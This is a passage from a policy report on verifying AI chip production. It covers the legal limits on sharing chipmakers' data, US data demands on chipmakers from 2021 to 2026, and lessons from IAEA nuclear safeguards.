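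The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are stricter about some kinds of data. They treat an exchange of information about current or future production capacity between competitors as a likely restriction of competition "by object", which means a competition authority need not prove any effect on the market. They also cover exchanges through a third party.

Competition law would hardly affect a confidential declaration to a government agency, because the declaration is not an exchange between competitors. The legal risk arises when the verifier shares results with the companies. If it found a gap between the HBM that Samsung had shipped and the HBM that TSMC had received, it might want to show each company the other's records. But Samsung, while supplying TSMC, also runs a competing foundry. The verifier would have to settle the discrepancy without revealing anything about TSMC's business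 beyond the disputed shipments.

### Securities law

Insider-trading law restricts what employees and other recipients may do with unpublished production figures, because these can move share prices. TSMC publishes its revenue every month, and anyone who knew beforehand that its output of AI chips had fallen by a fifth could make money by selling shares in TSMC or Nvidia.

Securities law doesn't prevent a company from reporting to a regulator. In the United States, Regulation FD says that a company that gives important information to certain investors or market professionals must also make it public, but the rule doesn't apply to confidential reports to government agencies, or to foreign issuers such as TSMC. EU law allows a company to disclose inside information in the normal exercise of its duties, which should include making legally required declarations. US law bars federal employees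 from trading on what they learn at work. An international inspectorate would need a similar rule for its own staff, and could reduce the temptation to trade by collecting detailed figures only after companies had published their results. However, this could delay the discovery of a diversion by up to several months.

### Protection for data held by the US government

Once a US agency has a company's figures, the *Trade Secrets Act* forbids federal employees to disclose them "to any extent not authorized by law". The Act covers "confidential statistical data" as well as trade secrets, so it would protect an output figure that was too old or too general to be a trade secret. An offender loses their job and can go to prison for up to a year. But Congress can authorise disclosure by passing another law, and three other statutes set further rules on when an agency may release the data.

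The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, bars officials from releasing export licence applications, required reports and similar material to the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. It also protects information obtained under a treaty, which could include another country's chip declarations. Committees of Congress can request the material, and a full committee can vote to disclose it. Agencies may share it with each other, but no clause covers sharing it with an ally or an international body. Because the Trade Secrets Act punishes disclosure that no law authorises, a cautious official would refuse to send TSMC's figures abroad without clearer permission.

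The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad power to demand records and inspect premises, including for studies of the industrial base. The U.S. Code's *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* bars the government from publishing or disclosing information that a company has asked to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. This wording is stricter than the export-control rule, which concerns disclosure to the public. It would probably also forbid a confidential transfer to an inspectorate until the president made that determination.

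Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a bill in Congress would extend them by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* that President Trump was still using the Act in late October. The power to demand records continues for two years after the Act lapses, so it would have continued past the September deadline even if the Act had lapsed then.

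Anyone, including a competitor, can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold confidential business information. Until 2019, an agency withholding data that it had required a company to submit usually had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such data harder to obtain in future. The Supreme Court rejected the harm test that year in a case about grocery stores' food stamp revenue. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the main question is now whether the company customarily keeps the information private. Chipmakers can easily show this for yields and customer lists, but a total that Nvidia has announced is no longer confidential.

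The Court left open whether the government must also have promised secrecy. Several later courts have held that no promise is needed, according to *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. But under the Justice Department's guidance, data loses its confidential status if the agency announced beforehand that it would publish the data. The exemption applies only to requests from the public and does not authorize sharing records with a foreign government.

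### What a treaty or statute could change

Congress could fill the gap on sharing with a single clause, as it has for chemical weapons. *22 USC 6744* exempts confidential business information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Convention from public-records requests, with an exception for information meant for the Technical Secretariat, the staff of the body that inspects chemical plants. A chip statute could likewise name the inspectorate as a lawful recipient and keep the same figures from the public.

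Companies might argue that such a law takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to the government's use and disclosure of test data that had cost it more than $23.6 million. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the US Constitution. Monsanto could claim compensation for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress had given notice that the government might disclose it. By this reasoning, a chip law should apply to future declarations and state from the start who will see them. The government might have to compensate companies if it shares figures they have already submitted under a promise of secrecy.

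The analogy is imperfect because Monsanto submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, and in a 2015 case about raisins the Court held that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. An export licence is closer to Monsanto's permit, so requiring disclosure as a condition of a licence would be easier to defend than requiring it of every chipmaker. The legal scholar Kapczynski argues that governments can require disclosure as a condition of taking part in a market whenever the information helps to explain a product or service. That principle fits safety data better than yield, which does not help a buyer understand how the finished chip works.

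| Restriction | What would lift it | What would still need consent |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | A statute that authorises the transfer and binds the recipients | Disclosure beyond what the statute requires |
| Confidentiality clauses | A binding order in the disclosing company's own country | Voluntary declarations, from the company and often its customers |
| South Korea's technology law | Official approval, or an amendment | A voluntary declaration |
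| Taiwan's technology law | The owner's authorisation, or a statute | A voluntary declaration |
| China's data and secrecy laws | Official approval | A voluntary declaration, which would need official approval too |
| Competition law | Reporting only to the verifier | Nothing, because consent is no defence |
| Securities law | A ban on trading by the verifier's staff, and delayed reporting | Nothing |
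| US limits on sharing submitted data | A clause naming the foreign or international recipient | Sharing before such a clause exists |

A treaty can remove these obstacles only in the countries that join it. If Taiwan stayed out, an agreement between the United States and China would leave TSMC's records under Taiwanese law. The United States could still press for the records by threatening to withhold the American technology that TSMC's factories need, but any consent it obtained this way would be reluctant.

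Compelling a company to disclose also works better for documents than for explanations. A company ordered to provide yield data can hand over thousands of accurate files and leave the verifier to work out which losses each one counts. Any trials held before a treaty would be voluntary, and TSMC would probably need Nvidia's permission to test a reconciliation of its output of Nvidia's chips.

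## What have governments obtained from chipmakers so far?

The United States has made four main requests for chipmakers' data since 2021. The first was voluntary, but later ones made disclosure a condition of receiving subsidies, selling certain chips or exporting them to China. None aimed to count every AI chip, but they show which figures companies will give a government and how much pressure it takes to get them.

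### The 2021 questionnaire

In 2021 a worldwide chip shortage was stopping car factories, and US officials wanted to know where the bottlenecks were. On 24 September the Bureau of Industry and Security published a questionnaire for companies throughout the supply chain, with answers due by 8 November. The bureau asked sellers for their annual sales from 2019 to 2021. For the products with the largest backlogs, it also asked for the past month's sales, where they were made and packaged, and the share of sales that went to each of the top three customers. Other questions covered delivery times, stocks, spare capacity and how a company divided its output when it could not meet demand, but no question covered yield.

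Even complete answers would not have been enough to calculate a production balance. The form asked for stocks in days of supply, which reveals little about the number of chips, because a company that doubles both its sales and its stock reports the same figure. The customer names would have been more useful to a verifier. Buyers had to state how much of each product they bought, but the form mentioned suppliers only in a question about broken delivery promises, so the sellers' customer lists were the main way to connect one company's sales with another's purchases.

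Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned on the day the request was published that the government would consider all its options, including the Defense Production Act, according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021). By late October several companies, including Intel, SK Hynix and the German chipmaker Infineon, had indicated they would answer. TSMC said it was still considering its response but would "never provide our confidential client information".

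Just before the deadline, The Japan Times reported that some people in Taiwan and South Korea feared Washington was demanding trade secrets. TSMC had already responded, and said its response contained nothing about specific customers. South Korea's finance ministry said the country's companies were preparing a "voluntary submission" and negotiating with Washington over how much to include. Korean media expected them to comply only in part.

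The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reports that more than 150 organisations replied, including nearly every major chip producer. The department published its findings in January 2022 as medians and general descriptions, without any company's figures. The median buyer's stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* notes that this median came from only 25 chip users. The department also identified the products in shortest supply, and its examples were all older types, made at 40 nanometres or above. Its figure for how fully factories were running came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, not from the replies.

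Some companies had sent answers with little detail or none at all, and the department said it was following up with those companies. The department never used the Defense Production Act to force TSMC to name its customers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days*, the US government took a risk by demanding confidential data, and in the end only acknowledged that the shortage would be hard to solve quickly.

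The government did use the Act's power to demand records in a later survey, which Congress had ordered in a defence law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) surveyed organisations that design, make or distribute chips in the United States. Such a survey can compel Nvidia to answer questions about its own business, but it is much harder to use against a factory in Taiwan or South Korea, where most AI chips and their memory are made.

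### Yield forecasts in exchange for subsidies

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States. In March 2023 the Commerce Department published guidance on the financial forecasts that applicants should submit. The department asked for the planned factory's capacity, utilisation (the share of that capacity in use), expected yield, and selling price in the first year and afterwards, for each type of wafer. It also asked for labour and material costs.

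The department needed these figures to judge how large a subsidy each project required. Companies receiving more than $150 million would also have to return part of any profits that greatly exceeded their forecasts. Yield affects these profits because a factory that forecasts 60 per cent and achieves 75 per cent has a quarter more chips to sell from the same wafers. Applicants therefore had a reason to forecast low yields, which would make their projects look less profitable and more in need of help.

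South Korean companies worried that disclosing their yields and prices together would reveal their costs. The US Commerce Department, which was asking for these figures, was also negotiating subsidies with two American competitors, Intel and Micron. South Korean officials took the companies' complaints to Washington, and TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said publicly that some of the subsidy conditions were unacceptable. The department promised to keep the information confidential.

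The companies still applied, and by the end of 2024 the department had awarded up to $6.6 billion to TSMC, $6.2 billion to Micron, $4.7 billion to Samsung and $458 million to SK Hynix. It therefore reached agreements with the leading AI chip foundry and all three makers of HBM. The applications are still confidential, so outsiders don't know how precise the yield forecasts were, or whether any company negotiated permission to leave a question unanswered.

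These applications are the closest any government is known to have come to collecting yields from all four companies. But they contained forecasts for American factories, most of which did not exist yet, while a verifier would need the actual yields of factories already operating in Taiwan and South Korea. The department pays the subsidies in stages, as companies reach construction and production targets, so it has a reason to check some real output later.

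A company could also avoid the questions by not applying for an award. TSMC planned to invest more than $65 billion in Arizona, so its award covered about a tenth of the cost. That was enough to get TSMC to answer questions about those factories, but it probably would not have disclosed its records in Taiwan for the same money.

### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

The next demand followed a failure of export controls. US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. In an August 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that the dies had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products.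 Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

Moolenaar, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024. This is plausible given the $500 million involved. At $17,500 per wafer, the price Epoch AI gives for a newer and more expensive process, that sum would buy about 28,600 wafers. With 60 dies on each, as in the earlier example, that is 1.7 million dies before any losses.

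TSMC's production balance could have been correct throughout. TSMC made the wafers, recorded them and sold them to Sophgo, which paid for them but lied about what the dies were for and who would use them. A verifier who compared TSMC's output with its sales would therefore have found nothing missing. To uncover the diversion, the verifier would have had to follow the dies to the packaging firm and ask what they became, or ask Sophgo to account for its finished products.

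### A rule based on what foundries can measure

Before 2025, US guidance was for foundries to be suspicious of any chip that combined more than 50 billion transistors with HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that this test was too easy to evade. Some chips with fewer transistors could exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging firm build it into a more powerful product that the foundry never saw. The foundry could not always check the customer's claims, because its contract might forbid it to analyse the design file. Even with permission, it might struggle to work out a chip's performance from the file.

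In January 2025 the bureau issued the foundry due diligence rule, which relies on two simpler measures. One is the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, which the foundry knows because it runs the process. The other is the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry and the packaging firm can establish together. They don't need to read the customer's design, because the rule estimates the number by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. If a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as 30 billion.

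The rule also reversed the burden of proof. It presumed that every logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or finer was a restricted AI chip for data centres, and required a licence to ship such chips anywhere in the world. A foundry or packaging firm could overcome the presumption in three ways:

- A designer with approved or authorised status under the rule vouches that the chip is below the performance limit.
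- The foundry confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, provided that the packaging takes place outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.
- A packaging firm approved by the US government confirms the transistor count.

The limit rises to as much as 40 billion transistors in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. One of its two authors is a former TSMC lawyer. CSIS points out that the rule affects many chips unrelated to AI, because an ordinary processor made at these nodes also needs someone acceptable to vouch for it.

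To qualify for authorised status at first, a designer had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a list of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry certain information for the US government. For each authorised designer, the foundry sends the bureau a quarterly report with the designer's name, address and contact person, a completed vetting form, and a list of the restricted or presumed-restricted chips it sold. The list gives each chip's product name, its model number if known, and the quantity sold. The first reports, due by 31 May 2025, covered sales from 31 January to 30 April.

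In 2021, TSMC refused to give Washington this kind of information. The new rule avoids the problem of confidentiality clauses by making the designer's consent a condition of authorised status. The bureau chose to collect the reports from foundries because very few foundries can make such chips, and those few have many customers. The reports do not have to include the number of wafers started, yield, scrap or factory capacity.

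### The largest designers are exempt

Foundries don't have to file these quarterly reports for chip designers that the US government has vetted and approved. The bureau's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The reports therefore leave out the companies that matter most to a count of AI chips.

Epoch AI estimates that four designers used nearly nine-tenths of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. All four are approved (Google through its parent, Alphabet), and other approved designers used some of the remaining capacity, so the reports probably omit more than 90 per cent of the AI chips made outside China.

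The exemption makes sense for export control, since the bureau was looking for designers like Sophgo that might be secretly working for Huawei, and had no reason to suspect Nvidia of this. But someone trying to establish total production would start with the largest designers. The bureau can require reports on an approved designer if it has concerns about that company, but it has not done so as a general policy.

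Extending the reports to every designer would be a fairly small step, since foundries already have the form and the staff to fill it in. The government would then get a quarterly count of the dies TSMC sold to Nvidia, which it could compare with the number of packages TSMC and other firms made for Nvidia. But a foundry could still hide dies by reporting a false yield. In the earlier example, it would report 42,000 dies sold and record the 3,000 hidden dies as scrap, which the form does not include.

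### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) sent the bureau detailed comments in March 2025. Its members include almost all of the American chip industry and nearly two-thirds of the non-US industry by revenue. The comments' section on foundries mostly asked the bureau to leave more chips out of the rule, and did not object to the quarterly reports. The association's largest members had little reason to object, because their own sales were exempt.

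One request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, far fewer than AI training normally requires. Another concerned multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. If the bureau insisted on a limit, the association suggested exempting up to 600 dies or ten wafers per production run for each end user. Prototypes are usually small and of little use for AI, but 600 full-size AI dies would be enough for 300 of the two-die accelerators in the earlier example, many times the monitoring threshold that Scher and colleagues propose. A verifier could accept the same exemption only if it also limited die size.

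The association's best practical objection was about timing. Before a foundry could ship wafers to an approved packaging firm, that firm had to confirm the transistor count of the finished chip. Because it had not yet received the wafers, it could only confirm what it planned to build. A verifier would face the same problem with any declaration made before packaging, and would need a second declaration afterwards stating what the packaging firm actually made.

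The association also asked whether "dummy" transistors count towards the limit. Designers add these inactive structures to keep the manufacturing process even across the die, which improves yield. Even a simple physical measure needs a precise definition, because a company near the limit will choose whichever counting method gives the lower number.

CSIS was more worried about the government's capacity to use what it collected. The bureau would depend heavily on companies' own statements, and it was unclear whether the bureau had the staff and systems to enforce the new rules. TSMC seems to have become more cautious than the rule required. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped sending wafers to packaging plants in China, even those belonging to approved firms.

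### The foundry rule in December 2026

The rule's legal status has been uncertain for much of its existence. Its worldwide licence requirement first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip export controls that the Biden administration issued in the same week. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Foundries could have argued that the licence requirement therefore no longer applied, which would have left the presumption about advanced chips with little effect.

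In an August 2026 letter, Moolenaar asked the bureau to state clearly that the foundry rule still applied. He wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed it from the start. TSMC had a strong reason to be careful regardless of legal opinion, because it faced a possible $1 billion penalty over the Huawei dies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) also postponed the deadline for designers from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Under the original rule, a designer could remain authorised after 13 April only if it had applied for approved status, and then for no more than 180 days after applying. The bureau made the change six days before the original deadline to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. It expected the extension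 to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

The quarterly reports may shrink once this deadline passes. A designer that applies on the last day will remain authorised until late June 2027. The foundry can stop reporting the designer's purchases if the bureau approves it, and the reports also end if the designer loses its authorised status without approval. Unless the rule changes again, by the second half of 2027 the reports could mostly cover new designers that applied within the previous 180 days.

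On 19 November 2026 the government narrowed the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the change affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Designers linked to China, Russia and other countries of concern can no longer rely on a transistor count by the foundry or an approved packaging firm, and need approved or authorised status instead. The same now applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) in the South Korean newspaper ETNews.

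The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from using front companies in Southeast Asia to order dies that stay below the transistor limit. 이 expects it to hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms, which account for six of the 24 approved packagers and used these routes to serve small designers quickly. The change also shows the weakness of the measures the bureau adopted in 2025, because a transistor count is easy to check but an AI processor can be split into several dies that each stay below the limit. For the countries it trusts least, the bureau has gone back to investigating the customer.

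The diversion of chips to China was drawing wide attention when the amendment came. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the amendment the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the November rule, lists no change to the quarterly reports or the 31 December deadline. By amending the foundry rule, the bureau confirmed that it considers that rule in force. But it also formally repealed the worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. The presumption may therefore have less effect on shipments to countries for which no licence is needed, and designers there may have less reason to accept quarterly reports.

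The November rule also created a new source of data. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. Because this exemption also applies to chips from approved designers, the government should learn about Nvidia chips going to American companies' data centres in those countries, although it still won't receive a foundry report on how many Nvidia dies TSMC made.

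### Exports of the H200 to China

In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful AI chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to disclose several figures about their business.

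The applicant must state how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. For the H200, this would give the government a number that Nvidia's investors and competitors don't have. The applicant must also list the chips' intended remote users in China and seven other places. This list goes further than an ordinary customer list because it includes customers who would only rent computing power from the buyer.

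Exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what the applicant has shipped for use in the United States since the chip went on sale there. The bureau's introduction describes this as a share of shipments, while the binding text compares total computing power. The two measures give the same limit for a single model with fixed performance. Nvidia reportedly held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. To export them all to China and Macau, it would need to have shipped at least 1.4 million for use in the United States.

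The cap gives the applicant an incentive to exaggerate its American sales, because every two extra chips it records as sold in the US allow one more export to China. A chip that a US customer buys and later resells abroad could also inflate the total. The bureau has said it will routinely confirm the accuracy of applications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The best way to check the sales figure would be to compare Nvidia's shipment records with those of the companies that received the chips. Independent laboratories must also test samples from every shipment, but they check the chips' performance, not the sales figures.

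The applicant must certify that making chips for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for American users, and must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders. This is the closest the government has come to demanding data on capacity allocation, but the applicant has only some of the relevant information. Nvidia, for example, knows what capacity it has booked at TSMC and could provide those records as supporting data. It does not know whether TSMC would otherwise have given that capacity to AMD or Google, or whether they would have used it for customers in the United States. TSMC could say much more reliably who would have received the capacity, but the rule does not require a certificate from the foundry.

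The certificate also describes what the factory would have made without the Chinese order. A verifier can check a declaration of actual production by counting wafers, but it cannot check a hypothetical production plan this way. A declaration of capacity booked and used would be easier to check and would reveal more about production.

Members of Congress have also tried to make companies track chips after sale. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act required exporters to equip restricted AI chips with a way to check their location, and to report credible information that a chip had been diverted. It also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where exported chips were and who was using them. Such a law could help find smuggled accelerators, but the bill applied only to finished products for export, so it would have missed dies taken before packaging.

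### Why companies complied

The four demands obtained very different information:

| Demand | Pressure to answer | What companies provided | What the government did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 questionnaire | Voluntary, with a threat of compulsion | Information on sales, stocks and bottlenecks, published as medians | TSMC's customer-specific data, and any yields |
| 2023 subsidy applications | No subsidy without an application | Confidential forecasts, which the guidance said should include yield, utilisation and price | Yields of existing factories in Asia |
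| 2025 foundry rule | Licence requirements and the risk of penalties | Names, products and quantities for authorised designers | Figures for the largest designers, and any yields |
| 2026 H200 rule | No export licence without the data | US unit sales, and statements about supply and capacity, from companies that apply | The foundry's own capacity records |

TSMC's behaviour is the best evidence of what leads a chipmaker to disclose customer information. In 2021 it withheld its customers' information from a voluntary survey, despite a threat to make disclosure compulsory, and suffered no known penalty. Four years later the foundry rule required customer names and quantities every quarter, and Moolenaar's committee believes that TSMC complied. By then disclosure was a legal duty, the customers covered had agreed to the reports, and the Huawei case had shown how expensive a mistake could be.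 It is impossible to tell which of these mattered most. The demand was also much smaller, since it left out TSMC's largest customers.

Nearly every major producer replied to the 2021 survey, and so many would probably not have done so without the threat. But the companies decided how much to reveal, and the government accepted incomplete answers. It mainly needed to find the bottlenecks, and medians were enough for that. A verifier looking for missing chips could not accept incomplete answers, because a company with something to hide would be the most likely to leave a question unanswered.

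Subsidies and export licences worked better because a company that wanted them had to answer. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the company wants the reward. Nvidia would give up a large market by refusing to apply for H200 licences, but a company that sold nothing to China could ignore the rule. A permanent system of production declarations would have to depend on something that no chipmaker can do without. The United States has this leverage over TSMC and the memory makers because their factories need American technology, and it used it to apply the foundry rule outside its own territory.

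Companies also knew that their answers would go to one government, which had promised confidentiality and which most of them already dealt with. None of these demands involved giving the figures to China or to an international inspectorate. The government also did not need to prove to anyone else that the figures were true. It could accept a company's statement and punish the company later if the statement was false, as it may do with TSMC. Two states that distrust each other could not rely on this method, because each would suspect the other of protecting its own companies from punishment.

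## How did nuclear inspection protect commercial secrets?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civil nuclear plants for more than fifty years on behalf of governments that often distrust each other. Its inspections, known as safeguards, check that uranium and plutonium from civil industry have not gone into weapons. Many of the plants contain trade secrets, so governments argued at length over what inspectors could see.

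### The fear of industrial spying

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 exempted the countries that already had nuclear weapons from inspection but required all other members to accept it throughout their civil nuclear industries. West Germany and Japan, whose companies hoped to compete with American and British ones, objected that inspectors would disrupt only their plants and learn only their secrets.

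*Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), an intelligence memo for the US Secretary of State, reported that West German politicians and scientists feared espionage by inspectors from communist countries. Hughes thought the deeper objections were political, such as the prospect of permanent second-class status. According to *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs* (1968), an Australian diplomatic report, a West German ambassador called industrial espionage a dead issue, but an official from his own foreign ministry contradicted him. The official said it still worried companies that made and processed nuclear fuel, because small adjustments to the fuel could be worth a lot of money in the long run. He added that some American fuel companies shared the concern.

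In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The offers were instrumental in persuading the main industrial countries to accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

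The offer placed only a limited burden on the United States. The government chose which plants to list and could remove any that took on national security work. The agreement did not take effect until 1980, and the IAEA first picked two reactors and one fuel factory from a list of more than 200 plants. Inspecting every American and British plant on offer would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia had therefore proposed concentrating on plants that had advanced designs or faced sensitive international competition, where an exemption would have been most valuable.

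In 2009, about three-quarters of the world's uranium enrichment capacity was in nuclear-weapon states, mostly without international inspection. Friend's *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* summarises a meeting of plant operators, inspectors and officials organised by URENCO, a British, German and Dutch enrichment company. Some delegates thought the arrangement unfair to the companies that had to accept inspection. Chipmakers would probably raise the same objection. TSMC would have good reason to refuse inspection if Intel's factories were exempt.

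### What the standard agreement protects

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for inspection agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons. It obliges the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The IAEA may share specific information only with its governing board and with staff who need it for their work. It cannot publish even summarised figures unless the board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

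The agreement also limits what the IAEA collects in the first place:

- The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs.
- A government can insist that inspectors read sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that no copy goes to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.
- On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and examine the plant's records.
- A government can reject individual inspectors and send an escort with the others.
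- A government can request a separate balance around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information.

A separate material balance lets inspectors measure what enters and leaves a sensitive step without seeing how the step works. In a chip factory, this would protect some secrets, such as the settings of an etching machine, but not yield, which inspectors could work out from the chip counts before and after wafer testing.

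Restricting inspectors to agreed points seriously weakened inspections. Baker finds that this system, designed mainly for declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards. A 1997 addition, the Additional Protocol, gave inspectors access to more places. In return, governments can restrict what inspectors see there to protect commercial secrets. The chemical weapons treaty also uses this arrangement, called managed access.

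### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accountancy divides a plant into areas and calculates a balance for each one:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments and other recorded removals − closing stock**

Material unaccounted for, the difference between a plant's recorded and measured inventories of nuclear material, corresponds to the unexplained difference in the chip balance. It is almost never exactly zero at a plant that handles uranium as a gas or powder, because weighing and sampling are imprecise and some uranium sticks to the equipment. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the IAEA to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

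To decide whether a difference is suspicious, inspectors compare it with the measurement error they expect. Suppose a plant handles 10,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, and the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent, or 20 kilograms. The IAEA expects roughly this accuracy from an enrichment plant. If nothing is missing, the difference will exceed 33 kilograms (1.645 standard deviations) in only one year in twenty, so inspectors could set their alarm threshold at 33 kilograms. But if someone took exactly that amount, the alarm would go off only half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to be 66 kilograms.

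That is good enough for this plant, because the IAEA's detection goal for low-enriched uranium, the kind used in power stations, is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006, *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*). But at a plant ten times larger with the same percentage error, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be about 660 kilograms. The West German foreign ministry official had warned of this problem in 1968, saying that safeguards were accurate only to within 1 or 2 per cent, and that this share of the plutonium forecast for 1980 would be enough for several hundred weapons. The Australian diplomats noted that most of that plutonium would be unsuitable for weapons. The IAEA also uses cameras and seals, partly because accounting alone cannot detect small losses at large plants.

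Chips have the advantage that a verifier can count them exactly, however large the factory, but they are much easier than uranium to disguise as waste. An enrichment plant divides its uranium into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, called tails, and all the uranium-235 that entered must be in one or the other, apart from small losses. If an operator hides some of the product by claiming that its uranium-235 is in the tails, inspectors can check by weighing a tails cylinder and analysing a sample. A good die looks and weighs the same as a failed one, so a verifier would have to test them to tell them apart, probably with the designer's own test program.

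### Two hours' notice at the centrifuge hall

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make uranium for weapons if its operator rearranges the pipes or runs the uranium through repeatedly. Centrifuge designs are therefore both commercial and state secrets, and the companies did not want inspectors near the machines. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the US national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that the enrichment plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, refused to let inspectors in. Without access, he says, they could not give assurance that the plant was enriching uranium no further than it declared.

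*Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes a compromise between inspection and commercial secrecy. In 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) formed the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. After two and a half years, they chose "limited-frequency unannounced access". Operators agreed to admit inspectors to the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request. The participants expected 4 to 12 such visits a year at plants that could perform up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work annually (the usual measure of enrichment capacity).

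The project had considered ways to keep inspectors out altogether. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) reduced 290 combinations of instruments and access arrangements to ten candidates in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, a US contribution to the project. In one arrangement they considered, plant staff would carry sealed instruments around the hall while the inspector waited outside. The inspector would have needed proof of where each instrument was and whether the staff had used it correctly, and they warned that this might not be practical. A chip verifier would face the same difficulty if it asked a foundry's engineers to test dies for it.

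Under the compromise, operators gave up exclusive control of their halls but kept the insides of the centrifuges secret. They had up to two hours to tidy up before each visit, and on most days no inspectors entered the hall. The biggest gap was that the project did not address undeclared feed. An operator could connect extra cylinders of uranium and make reactor fuel that never appeared in the accounts. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the approach still had no specific measure to detect this. The equivalent at a foundry would be an undeclared batch of AI wafers.

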